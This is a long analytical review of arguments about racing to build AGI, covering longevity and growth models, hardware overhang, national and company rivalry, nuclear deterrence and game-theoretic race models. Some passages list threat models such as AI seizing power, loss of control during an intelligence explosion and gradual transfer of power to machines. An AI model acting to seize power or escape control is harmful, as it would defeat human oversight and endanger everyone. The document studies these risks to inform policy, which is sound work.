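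Bostrom told the commenters that he does not endorse this moral view all things considered. He thinks it deserves some weight alongside others, and that moral views are easier to study one at a time. He agreed that people might quote the paper as a general argument for acceleration. He also said that governments do more for their present citizens than for people who might exist in the distant future. A commenter who supported him cited a survey in which people, asked in the plainest terms, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad. But people can care less about future generations than about themselves and still care enough to give up eleven years of a 1,100-year life by waiting.

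Other commenters asked why superintelligence should be the only way to live longer. Bostrom writes that if a 90 per cent reduction in age-related decline were clearly coming within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for AGI. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. In the comments, he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to go more slowly.

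The prospect of longer life strengthens the case for speed much more than greater wealth does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers AI that makes the economy grow faster but also raises the risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer (risk aversion above one), a benevolent planner will tolerate very little risk, however fast the growth. This is because even unlimited wealth then adds only a limited amount to people's welfare, while extinction takes all of it away. Bostrom notes that in a similar model by the economist Charles Jones, the tolerable risk is far higher if AI also lowers death rates.

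The numerical results of these models can be fragile. *The AI Dilemma* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's model to allow for a pause to work on safety. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in the code had affected the results on pausing. With the code corrected, pausing was best in some cases.

### Growth as a way through the danger

Someone who counts only extinction can still argue for speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, in which richer societies spend more on safety, suggested that faster growth could carry humanity through the time of perils sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give a more general version. They begin by assuming that the risk in any year depends only on the level of technology, A. A world with nuclear weapons and no reliable way to deter their use has one level of risk, and a world with engineered viruses but few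 vaccines has another. Write δ(A) for the yearly risk at level A, and dA/dt for the speed of progress. The total risk that humanity accumulates is:

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Humanity's chance of surviving for ever is exp(−X), where X is the hazard rate added up over all future time. The time spent at each level of technology is inversely proportional to the speed of progress, so faster progress lowers X by shortening the time at every dangerous level, just as it would if the time of perils shrank from two centuries to one. The faster route may look worse for a while because the danger arrives sooner, but it also ends sooner. Stopping would be worst of all, because humanity would stay at the same level of risk until a catastrophe happened.

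A temporary acceleration reduces total risk only if humanity eventually reaches safety. If the total risk is infinite, extinction is certain and a temporary acceleration does not change that, although a permanent one might make the total finite. Progress also has to stay ahead of where it would have been without the acceleration. If growth speeds up now but slows later, the effect is ambiguous, because humanity might reach a dangerous level of technology early and stay there longer.

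The result can also reverse if safety measures improve with time rather than with technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protective policy improves at a fixed pace. If technology grows slowly, total risk is finite and humanity has a chance of surviving, but faster growth outruns the policy, making total risk infinite and extinction certain. They think speed is much safer when regulation is optimal, because a society expecting rapid growth has more to lose and will spend more on protection. On that assumption, acceleration would probably reduce total risk or leave it unchanged, even if the policymaker cared little about the long run. But people who race accept more risk than they otherwise would, so it is odd to defend racing with a model that assumes optimal regulation.

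The argument from growth is also weakest for the danger that superintelligence itself creates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that some risk comes from making discoveries rather than living with them, and one of their examples is building an AI whose effects are unknown but immediate. They model this kind of yearly risk as proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ. If ζ is 1, going twice as fast doubles the risk per year but halves the number of years, so speed doesn't directly change the total risk. If ζ is above 1, running dangerous experiments at the same time is riskier than running them one after another, so going faster adds risk unless better policy makes up for it. A value above 1 seems plausible for AI, because developers who take their time can learn from one system's failures before building the next.

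*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) estimates a chance of about 6 per cent that faster science would make biological catastrophes worse. It gets this figure by multiplying a 25 per cent chance that experts are right about the scale of the danger, a 50 per cent chance that science can still affect when the danger begins, and a 50 per cent chance that science cannot speed humanity to safety. The figure does not carry over to AI, because few people doubt that the most dangerous systems still require more research.

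### Uncertainty before AGI

The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a strategic version of the argument in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). She thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI, in an "extended period of technological ambiguity" when governments don't know what their rivals can do or intend to do. They may assume the worst and arm themselves, which alarms their rivals. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union had crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the problem to be worse with AI because it is harder to observe than missiles. Getting to AGI sooner would shorten this period, and AGI might then help governments predict how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions.

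Kreps's argument has the same form as Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, but the dangerous condition to leave quickly is ambiguity. The time saved by moving faster depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumes 15 to 30 years, so moving twice as fast would save between 7 and 15 years. If AGI is only two years away, as many people who favour racing believe, moving twice as fast would save one year.

Kreps also assumes that governments and rival companies can see enough of each other's progress, through published evaluations or the amount of computing power in use, to form accurate expectations. She admits that a country that is open about its work may lose out to a secretive one, and that China might choose secrecy. A race makes this worse, because a country hoping to win has more reason to hide what it can do. If governments achieved this openness, it would reduce the ambiguity at any speed of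 development, so the argument supports monitoring at least as much as haste.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, takes the opposite view in the same collection. He argues that competition is already leading companies to cut corners. In 2025, they typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better-organised testing explains some of the change, but points out that companies still released models with known or easily found faults. The safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also allowed each company to relax its safeguards if others did.

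### Computing power that builds up during a pause

Another argument against delay, often called the hardware overhang, is that AI could advance abruptly when the delay ends. If governments stop companies from training more powerful AI while chips keep improving and factories keep making them, developers can use all this computing power at once when the pause ends. To take an invented figure, if the computing power available for the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a two-year pause could end in a sixteenfold jump. Society would have had no experience with the systems in between, and safety researchers no chance to study them. Bostrom adds that new algorithms could build up in the same way, and that a long enough pause might last until dangerous AI could run on consumer hardware, beyond anyone's control. McAleese also lists an overhang among the things that could make AI riskier.

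The size of the jump depends on how the pause works. A LessWrong commenter replied to Bostrom that a successful pause would also stop progress in chips and algorithms, and would last until people agreed it was safe to continue. Those conditions are demanding, but smaller measures could also reduce the jump. Governments could limit the supply of chips as well as their use, or lift the restrictions gradually so that developers had to build the intermediate systems first. Chip makers might also invest less if their largest customers could not train new models.

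A sudden jump after a pause is a reason to avoid stopping and starting, but not to go faster than usual. Racing might use up spare computing power sooner, but it also leads companies to build more data centres and buy more chips. If someone then discovered a much more efficient algorithm, more hardware would be ready to run it.

### Rivals and the effect of haste on safety work

The launch-timing models above all assume a single decision-maker who can wait as long as seems best. Tan, in *The Suicide Region*, finds that rivalry makes decision-makers race to launch first, even though one acting alone would do best to wait. Binder's formula partly explains this. The chance that a reckless rival will launch first is another danger that grows with waiting, so it acts like an addition to h. A government that fears for its own survival also has a higher h than humanity as a whole. If it puts the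 risk to its survival at 1 per cent a year, it will want to launch once the transition risk has fallen to 9 per cent, although humanity would do better to wait more than 20 years longer.

The models also keep g fixed, however much developers hurry. Suppose AGI would normally take five years, racing could cut that to two, and AGI is launched as soon as it is ready. The starting risk is still 20 per cent, and the two background rates are the ones from the earlier cases. The table shows the chance that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch, and the chance that humanity survives.

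| Path to AGI | A living person sees success | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| Five years, safety improving 10% a year | 77.5% | 87.4% |
| Two years, safety improving 10% a year | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| Two years, safety improving 5% a year | 77.9% | 81.7% |
| Two years, no safety progress | 76.1% | 79.8% |

If only extinction counts, racing is worse in every row of the table. If the deaths of living people also count, racing is better by two percentage points, assuming it does not slow safety work at all. Almost all of this advantage disappears if racing halves the rate of safety progress. If racing stops safety progress altogether, the slower path is better even for the people whom speed was supposed to save.

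Racing could also improve safety work if, as Bostrom expects, researchers learn much faster once they have the real system. But they would need time to study it before launch, and the shorter testing periods Brundage describes suggest that competition takes that time away.

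## The argument for reaching AGI before a rival

Many people who argue from rivalry accept that haste is dangerous. They think it is less dangerous than letting a dictatorship reach superintelligence first.

### The national version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for reaching AGI first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series Situational Awareness. He mainly compares the situation to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into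 less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the coalition's.

Aschenbrenner thinks China could win a race to AGI. In the decade before he wrote, China had built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total, and it could steal the algorithms it lacked. A Chinese victory might also be permanent, because a ruler with obedient robots as soldiers and police, and a nearly perfect way to detect disloyalty, would not have to fear a coup or uprising. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the right values are, and wants to preserve democracy because it lets people correct their mistakes.

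Aschenbrenner also argues that a treaty would fail. In the 1980s the superpowers could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would have gained little. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on all nuclear weapons, under which a country with one secret crash programme could overpower everyone else. By the time the rival governments took the dangers of AI seriously, they would understand that falling a few months behind might mean falling behind for good. If he is right, a democracy that holds back only lets someone else build superintelligence, and that builder may be less careful.

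Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a related plan in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He wanted a coalition of democracies to scale up AI quickly and gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would then share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in return for their support, according to a passage quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Tegmark reports that Amodei and the research organisation RAND call this strategy the "entente". Tegmark argues that it would harm American security.

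Official bodies soon used similar language. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in Katzke and Futerman, 2024, *The Manhattan Trap*). The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory "imperative" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025, *Against racing to AGI*).

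The Commission named AGI as the goal, but a government can want to win at AI without wanting AGI. In December 2024, Katzke and Futerman thought most American politicians wanted to stay ahead of China in technology generally, which doesn't require a race to superintelligence. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. Nobody can tell how much risk the lead would be worth without those answers.

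### The company version

A company can make a similar argument about its less careful competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be "reckless". Anthropic has looked for a "middle way", trying to show that a careful company can succeed commercially so that others have to compete with it on safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that the risk depends on how developers train and test their systems, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold a system back when something looks wrong. If several companies will build powerful AI anyway and a careful one withdraws, the remaining builders are less careful on average.

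This argument is more modest than Aschenbrenner's because it doesn't require anyone to gain a decisive advantage, and it doesn't obviously require the careful company to be first. A developer a few months behind the leader could still study very capable systems, sell safe products and advise lawmakers. But the argument holds only if the developer's example does more to make competitors careful than its research does to speed them up. That is doubtful if Zuckerberg is right that companies copy one another's innovations within months, since they have a stronger commercial reason to copy a new capability than a new precaution.

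Amodei denies that Anthropic has rushed to stay at the frontier. He says the company has tried to put "caution over speed", but in September 2026 he concluded that even this was not enough and that developers must improve their models more slowly. A few days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. In posts quoted in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026), Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

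On 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, led a joint statement of the accusation, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it has quietly weakened its safety pledges. They include Nate Soares, who wants work on superintelligence to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent accelerationist. The Center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) alleges a gap between the company's safety branding and its conduct. In *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement within a week, and that Anthropic's stock-market launch on 19 November raised over $81 billion.

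A long list of signatures doesn't show that Anthropic is racing. A company could lead the field without racing if it would have worked just as fast, and taken the same risks, with no competitors. Outsiders can't observe what it would have done, but they can watch what it does when taking a precaution would mean losing its place. Anthropic's safety policy has allowed it to relax safeguards if others do, as Brundage pointed out. That is hard to reconcile with the hope that a careful leader will make the others more careful.

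Amodei's call for a slowdown counts only somewhat in Anthropic's favour. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that commercial competition makes the dangers worse but points out that Anthropic is winning it. A rule that slowed every company equally would leave the leader in front. However, it is also the only kind of slowdown that doesn't require the leader to give up its position to someone less careful, so we would expect the same proposal from a sincere company as from a self-interested one.

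### Whether a lead would be decisive

Situational Awareness lists several ways in which superintelligence might defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers. Mouse-sized drones could cross the border and sabotage weapons. Automated factories could build thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile, and superhuman hackers could cripple an enemy's forces. Faster research would improve all of these and perhaps produce weapons nobody has imagined. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of a couple of years would mean complete dominance, and a few months might be enough if AI were rapidly improving itself.

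The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, or stop nearly all of those fired in reply. A first strike would have to hit submarines, lorries, aircraft and hidden stores at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work on the first attempt, with no realistic rehearsal, so Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could reliably estimate its chances. The defender could make the task harder by using decoys, moving weapons at random, and cutting its command systems off from outside networks. It could also keep missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy navies cannot follow. Hacking might disable the defender's command systems, but probably only for a while.

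A perfect missile shield would not be enough either. Smugglers get large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a government could use the same routes for small nuclear bombs. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that no missile defence could intercept, apparently in part because it worries about American defences.

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, where each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can outbid a stronger one. North Korea has about 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. By the same reasoning, AGI could make a country enormously rich without enabling it to conquer a nuclear-armed rival. If Fearon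 is right, China could not conquer America even if it reached AGI first, and Aschenbrenner's claim that the survival of the free world is at stake is much too strong.

Supporters of racing can reply that Fearon assumes the defender has time to adapt. If weapons advanced by decades in two years, new submarines and decoys might come too late. Fearon accepts that delays could matter, especially for conventional forces, and that a country able to protect its own networks while disabling its enemy's might gain a great deal in the short run. But the attacker also needs time to turn designs into factories, and factories into trained forces. It must also be nearly certain of success, because the defender needs only a few of its bombs to survive the attack.

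Fearon is more convincing about conquest than about lesser kinds of domination. He thinks AGI could help a country seize territory that its nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital, and gives a Chinese attack on Taiwan as an example where better targeting might matter. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they would depend on an ally for nuclear deterrence against the country leading in AGI. These are serious reasons to care who is ahead, but they justify taking less risk than a danger of being conquered would.

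A lead also has to be large enough for the leader to dominate its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI passing through a series of capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If progress is gradual, arriving first gives a country little advantage unless it then pulls well ahead. That can be difficult because catching up is often easier than making new advances, and followers can train their models on the leader's output.

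Rivals can also steal the technology. On a common five-point scale of cybersecurity, only the highest level can withstand attacks by the best-resourced governments, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at about level 2 or 3. Aschenbrenner, who is at least as worried, warned in 2024 that China could steal the key algorithms, or even a finished model, and then get through the intelligence explosion sooner by taking fewer precautions. If a laboratory is badly protected, hurrying may bring the rival's AGI forward too. One reply is that a thief still needs chips to run the model, and the United States has far more of them than China. That is probably the best reason to expect an American lead to survive theft, but cutting safety tests does nothing to increase the American advantage in chips.

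An intelligence explosion might still turn a small lead into a decisive one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a country has a decisive advantage only if it controls its own AI, and that control is hardest when AI is improving that fast. Bauschard similarly argues that if AI becomes so powerful that factories, energy and allies no longer matter, we need some reason to believe the United States would still be in charge of it.

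### Spending a lead on safety

Aschenbrenner wants a lead partly for safety. He thinks developers may need to stop for about six months during the intelligence explosion, or devote much of their computing power to alignment research. A country well ahead can "cash in" part of its lead to do so. In Situational Awareness, he says a two-year lead would leave room for this, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

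If the leader's intelligence explosion takes a year and the rival begins an identical one six months later, a six-month pause halfway through the leader's would make both finish on the same day. How long the leader can safely pause depends on how large a lead it needs to dominate. If two months are enough, it can pause for four. But if it is really only two months ahead, that pause will leave it two months behind, and the rival will dominate it. If domination takes a two-year lead, the leader can pause for all six months without giving up dominance, because a six-month lead was too short to provide it. The American lead is measured in months, so anyone whose plan needs a two-year lead first has to explain how the US would gain the rest.

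The United States as a whole holds the lead over China, but companies make most of the decisions about whether to use it to slow down. If the leading American company stops for two months, another American company will probably overtake it before a Chinese one does, so a company acting alone would just give up its own lead. Only an authority able to hold back all the American laboratories together could use the country's lead this way, and Trump and Bessent have rejected a slowdown. Amodei's proposal for industry-wide rules at least addresses this difficulty, though Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

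Promises to spend resources on safety have not always lasted. OpenAI committed a fifth of its computing power to a team working on superintelligence alignment. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to a press report cited by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, never kept the commitment. The company made that decision in peacetime, with no rival government about to overtake it. The pressure to carry on would be far greater if safety tests were going badly and China was catching up. Aschenbrenner expects that with a two-month lead the United States would "almost certainly" race ahead without restraint. The safety margin would then disappear in the kind of close contest he fears.

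He hopes to avoid this by making China give up. Once it is clear that America will win, he would have America offer China a promise not to interfere in its affairs and a share of the benefits if it accepted safety rules. He takes the nuclear non-proliferation regime as his precedent. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty restrained countries that did not yet have the bomb. When it came into force in 1970, the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and was allowed to keep them. The treaty is therefore little evidence that a superpower would accept permanent inferiority to its main rival, especially if it could still try sabotage or attack.

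### Katzke and Futerman's internal critique

Katzke and Futerman argue that if the racing side's assumptions are true, racing is disastrous. The first assumption is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and act rationally to protect their survival.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a government that expects to be at another's mercy has every reason to steal the technology or to stop the project by force. If it can steal the technology, the leader gains little by hurrying, and if it can't, the leader risks being attacked. They consider three reasons the rival might not steal or attack. The rival might not understand what is at stake, but then it would not be racing either, and the leader would have no need to hurry. The leader might hide its progress, but it would have to conceal data centres, energy use, supply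 chains and the movements of researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or the rival might hold off because it thinks it can win, but then the race is close and the leader has no safety margin.

They then argue that an AI able to overwhelm a superpower's armed forces would be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it. The makers would also be more likely to lose control, because a decisive advantage requires capabilities to jump too quickly for rivals to respond, which would leave safety researchers equally little time.

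Even a controlled superintelligence might destroy what Aschenbrenner wants to defend. Whoever ran the American project would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over the Chinese, and a race would have required them to work quickly and in secret. Aschenbrenner's own argument for democracy, that nobody can be trusted to know the right values, strengthens this worry because it also applies to the company managers or officials in charge of an American superintelligence. Fearon similarly sees little sense in racing to acquire the most extreme powers people imagine for AGI, since no system of accountability would be secure enough to let us trust even our own leaders with them.

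Supporters of racing have good replies to parts of this. A rival that attacked would also risk nuclear war, so war is a real danger but far from certain. An American project could have judges, legislators and inspectors, and even a flawed one might be better than a project run by a dictatorship. Most importantly, the danger of losing control remains if America holds back and China builds the same system, so it counts against racing only to the extent that racing increases the total danger.

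An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows why that last point matters. In it, the American government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, although this endangers everybody. Katzke and Futerman accept this, and want to lower the second figure through an agreement that each side can verify. If the agreement brought the risk from China below 10 per cent, the American government would prefer to hold back too. The critique therefore shows that a race is very bad for both countries, but it doesn't by itself show that either should withdraw.

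### Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections, and restraint by one side

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also begin by granting the racing side most of its assumptions. One of their three objections is that alignment prevents only some of the ways AGI could cause a catastrophe. They list five: AI seizing power, deliberate misuse by whoever controls the AI, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines that each do what their users ask. Any of these could happen long after the first AGI is built, and a country that won the race with a perfectly obedient system would still face the last four.

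Their second objection is that several of these dangers need social remedies, which take time. Better AI may help align the next system, but it can't speed up a proper public debate in a democracy or quickly persuade two hostile governments to trust each other. Racing also encourages secrecy, which makes public debate harder.

The third objection is about technical safety research, which advocates of racing rely on to make speed acceptable. Much of this research consists of tests that show when a system is too dangerous to develop further or release. These tests are little use to a developer who cannot stop without falling behind. Also, if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each model and use it in their work before a more capable one replaces it.

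On the third point, a supporter of racing can use Bostrom's argument that safety research goes much faster once researchers have the real system, and add that a country with more chips can use more AI to do that research. But someone has to assign the chips to safety, and in a close race the rival may be using comparable chips to get ahead.

Supporters of racing can answer all three objections by arguing that a country which holds back alone gives its lead away. It would still face most of the dangers of a race and would have less say in how anyone handled them. Bauschard thinks Amodei's case about China is largely asserted, but agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. They think this scenario is unrealistic, because no rival is certain to race and one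 that sees restraint is less likely to. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from 2024, goes further and claims that presenting AI as a struggle for national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely.

American racing plausibly encourages Chinese racing, but it is less certain that China would respond to American restraint with its own. A government that believed a lead was decisive might see a chance to take it. Neither critique depends on trusting a rival to reciprocate, though. Katzke and Futerman want each side's restraint to depend on evidence of the other's, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want agreements backed by inspection and penalties, with threats of sabotage as a possible stopgap. The objection to one-sided restraint is strong, but it defeats these proposals only if verification is impossible.

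A country that fears losing its lead also has a reason to protect it by means other than speed. It can slow a rival through export controls and better security while still taking its time over its own tests. China might well resent this, but protecting a model from theft doesn't make it more likely to escape control. Aschenbrenner puts locking down the laboratories first in his list of what America must do to stay ahead.

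## How fear of losing makes both sides race

In Katzke and Futerman's example, a government builds superintelligence because it fears that its rival will. But the rival is making the same calculation, and each side's decision depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory shows how two governments that both fear a catastrophe can still end up racing towards one.

### One game, two beliefs about the prize

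Suppose two countries are each choosing whether to develop AGI cautiously or to race. The chance of a catastrophe is 5 per cent if both are cautious, 25 per cent if one races and 30 per cent if both do. If they make the same choice, each is equally likely to develop AGI first. A country that races alone is first 90 per cent of the time. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, and if there is no catastrophe, there is a prize of 100.

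If the winner takes the whole prize, two cautious countries can each expect 0.95 × 50, or 47.5. A lone racer can expect 0.75 × 90, or 67.5, while its cautious rival can expect 7.5. If both race, each can expect 35. If instead the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, a lone racer can expect 0.75 × (0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40), or 43.5, and its cautious rival 31.5.

| A country's choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if the winner takes all | Payoff if the prize splits 60 to 40 |
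|---|---|---|---|
| Caution | Caution | 47.5 | 47.5 |
| Race | Caution | 67.5 | 43.5 |
| Caution | Race | 7.5 | 31.5 |
| Race | Race | 35 | 35 |

When the winner takes all, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 35 each, even though they understand the danger and would prefer the 47.5 they would each get if both were cautious. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

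When countries believe the prize will split 60 to 40, each does better to be cautious if its rival is cautious, and to race if its rival races. This is a trust game, or stag hunt. Mutual caution and mutual racing are both stable once both countries expect them, and a country should choose caution if it thinks there is at least a 47 per cent chance that its rival will too. With the other assumptions unchanged, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game when the winner's expected share falls below two thirds. If it falls below about 54 per cent, caution is best whatever the rival does.

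Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the usual case for racing ranks the outcomes as in a prisoner's dilemma, and they reject that ranking. Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence is a trust game. The two games call for different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country would race even if it were certain its rival was being cautious, so an agreement needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs. In a trust game, good evidence that the other side is holding back may be enough to persuade a country to hold back too.

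### How much safety developers give up

Developers can also cut some precautions and keep others. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

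A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/µ. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

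s = µ/(en)

(If this is more than 1, teams take every precaution.) With more rivals, a team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A team that is far ahead can take every precaution and still win, but one that is barely ahead has to drop nearly all of them to stay ahead. The table shows the chance of disaster that these formulas give when µ is 2, meaning that the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

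| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more information usually raise the danger in this model. But if each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the danger, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent. When capability and enmity are both low, it can also be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

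People who want a large lead for the sake of safety can find some support here. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026) adds economic growth to the model and finds that a large enough lead, or enough trust between the teams, lets the leader choose the level of safety that is best for society and still win. But in both models the leader starts with its lead, so neither shows that a country can safely gain one by racing.

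### Tan's suicide region

One might expect both sides to stop if the catastrophe were bad enough. Tan, in the May 2026 draft of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they might not. Two countries are deciding when to launch AGI. A launch costs I and succeeds with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. Success is worth V, of which the follower gets a share S, and failure costs each country D. The expected payoffs are:

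Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares leading with following. Tan assumes that S is close to zero, so leading is better than following when V exceeds I/π. But a launch has a positive expected payoff only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", where countries launch even though they expect to lose by it.

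Suppose a launch has a cost of 10 and an 80 per cent chance of success, and a failed launch causes a catastrophe in which each country loses 500. Leading is better than following once V passes 12.5, but a launch has a positive expected value only when V is above 137.5. The suicide region lies between these two thresholds. If V is 100, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower 100, so each country wants to launch first, although both would have 0 if neither launched. Doubling the loss from a catastrophe makes the region larger, because the upper threshold rises to 262.5 while the lower one stays at 12.5.

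This reasoning assumes that if one country waits, the other launches anyway, with the same chance of disaster. With the original figures, a country unsure whether its rival would launch should wait if it puts the chance of a launch below 30 per cent. If the catastrophe is twice as bad, it should wait if it puts that chance below 65 per cent. So a worse disaster can deter a country that has some doubt about its rival. Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default because the model describes a race already under way. A popular version of the argument from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that "the rational move is to ignore the risk", but that is true only for a country convinced that its own restraint would change nothing.

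Tan also considers a country that believes its own AGI would be safer than its rival's. If it thinks its launch has an 80 per cent chance of success and its rival's only 70, a catastrophe with a harm of 500 adds 50 to the advantage of going first. The harm no longer cancels out, so a worse catastrophe gives the country more reason to race. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic both make similar arguments. If a country is right that its AGI would be safer, going first reduces the danger, as long as rushing does not eliminate its safety advantage. But both rivals can believe that their own AGI would be safer, in which case at least one of them is wrong.

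Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs, the first of which is liability. A developer would deposit money before launching and lose it if it launched without an independent safety certificate. To make the leader as cautious as a planner who cared about both countries, the deposit would have to be 2D, or 1,000 in the example. Tan accepts that nobody could deposit twice the cost of global ruin, but thinks a smaller sum would still help, especially against disasters that people survive. In the equations, the developer loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be misaligned. If it lost the deposit for any uncertified launch, as the text proposes, 200 would be enough. It is less clear who could collect the money from the United States or China.

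The other remedy is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause" that commits the winner to pass on part of its gains. In the example, the follower would need about 48 per cent, and this share approaches half as the catastrophe gets worse. There is also a commitment problem, because the winner would have to keep its promise after becoming the stronger side.

Tan expects monitoring to calm both sides while AGI is far away. But once AGI is close, a country that sees its rival about to launch might rush out an unsafe system of its own, so Tan would combine monitoring with sharing the gains from AGI.

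### When RAND's model allows coordination

Tan starts in the middle of a race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, start earlier, when two countries are still choosing between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

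(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is what a country expects to gain by accelerating alone. Using the chances from the worked game, where x is 0.1, that gain is 40 if the winner takes all and 8 if the prize is split 60 to 40. If the shared loss is 20, the winner-takes-all game is a prisoner's dilemma and the split-prize game is a trust game (Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game). A more even split, a greater shared danger or a smaller advantage from speed can each make caution stable.

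Both governments have to see the gain and the danger this way, and each has to know that the other does. Abraham and colleagues think this requires sharing information about the risks and verifying what each side is doing, because in all their games a country that expects its rival to accelerate will want to accelerate too.

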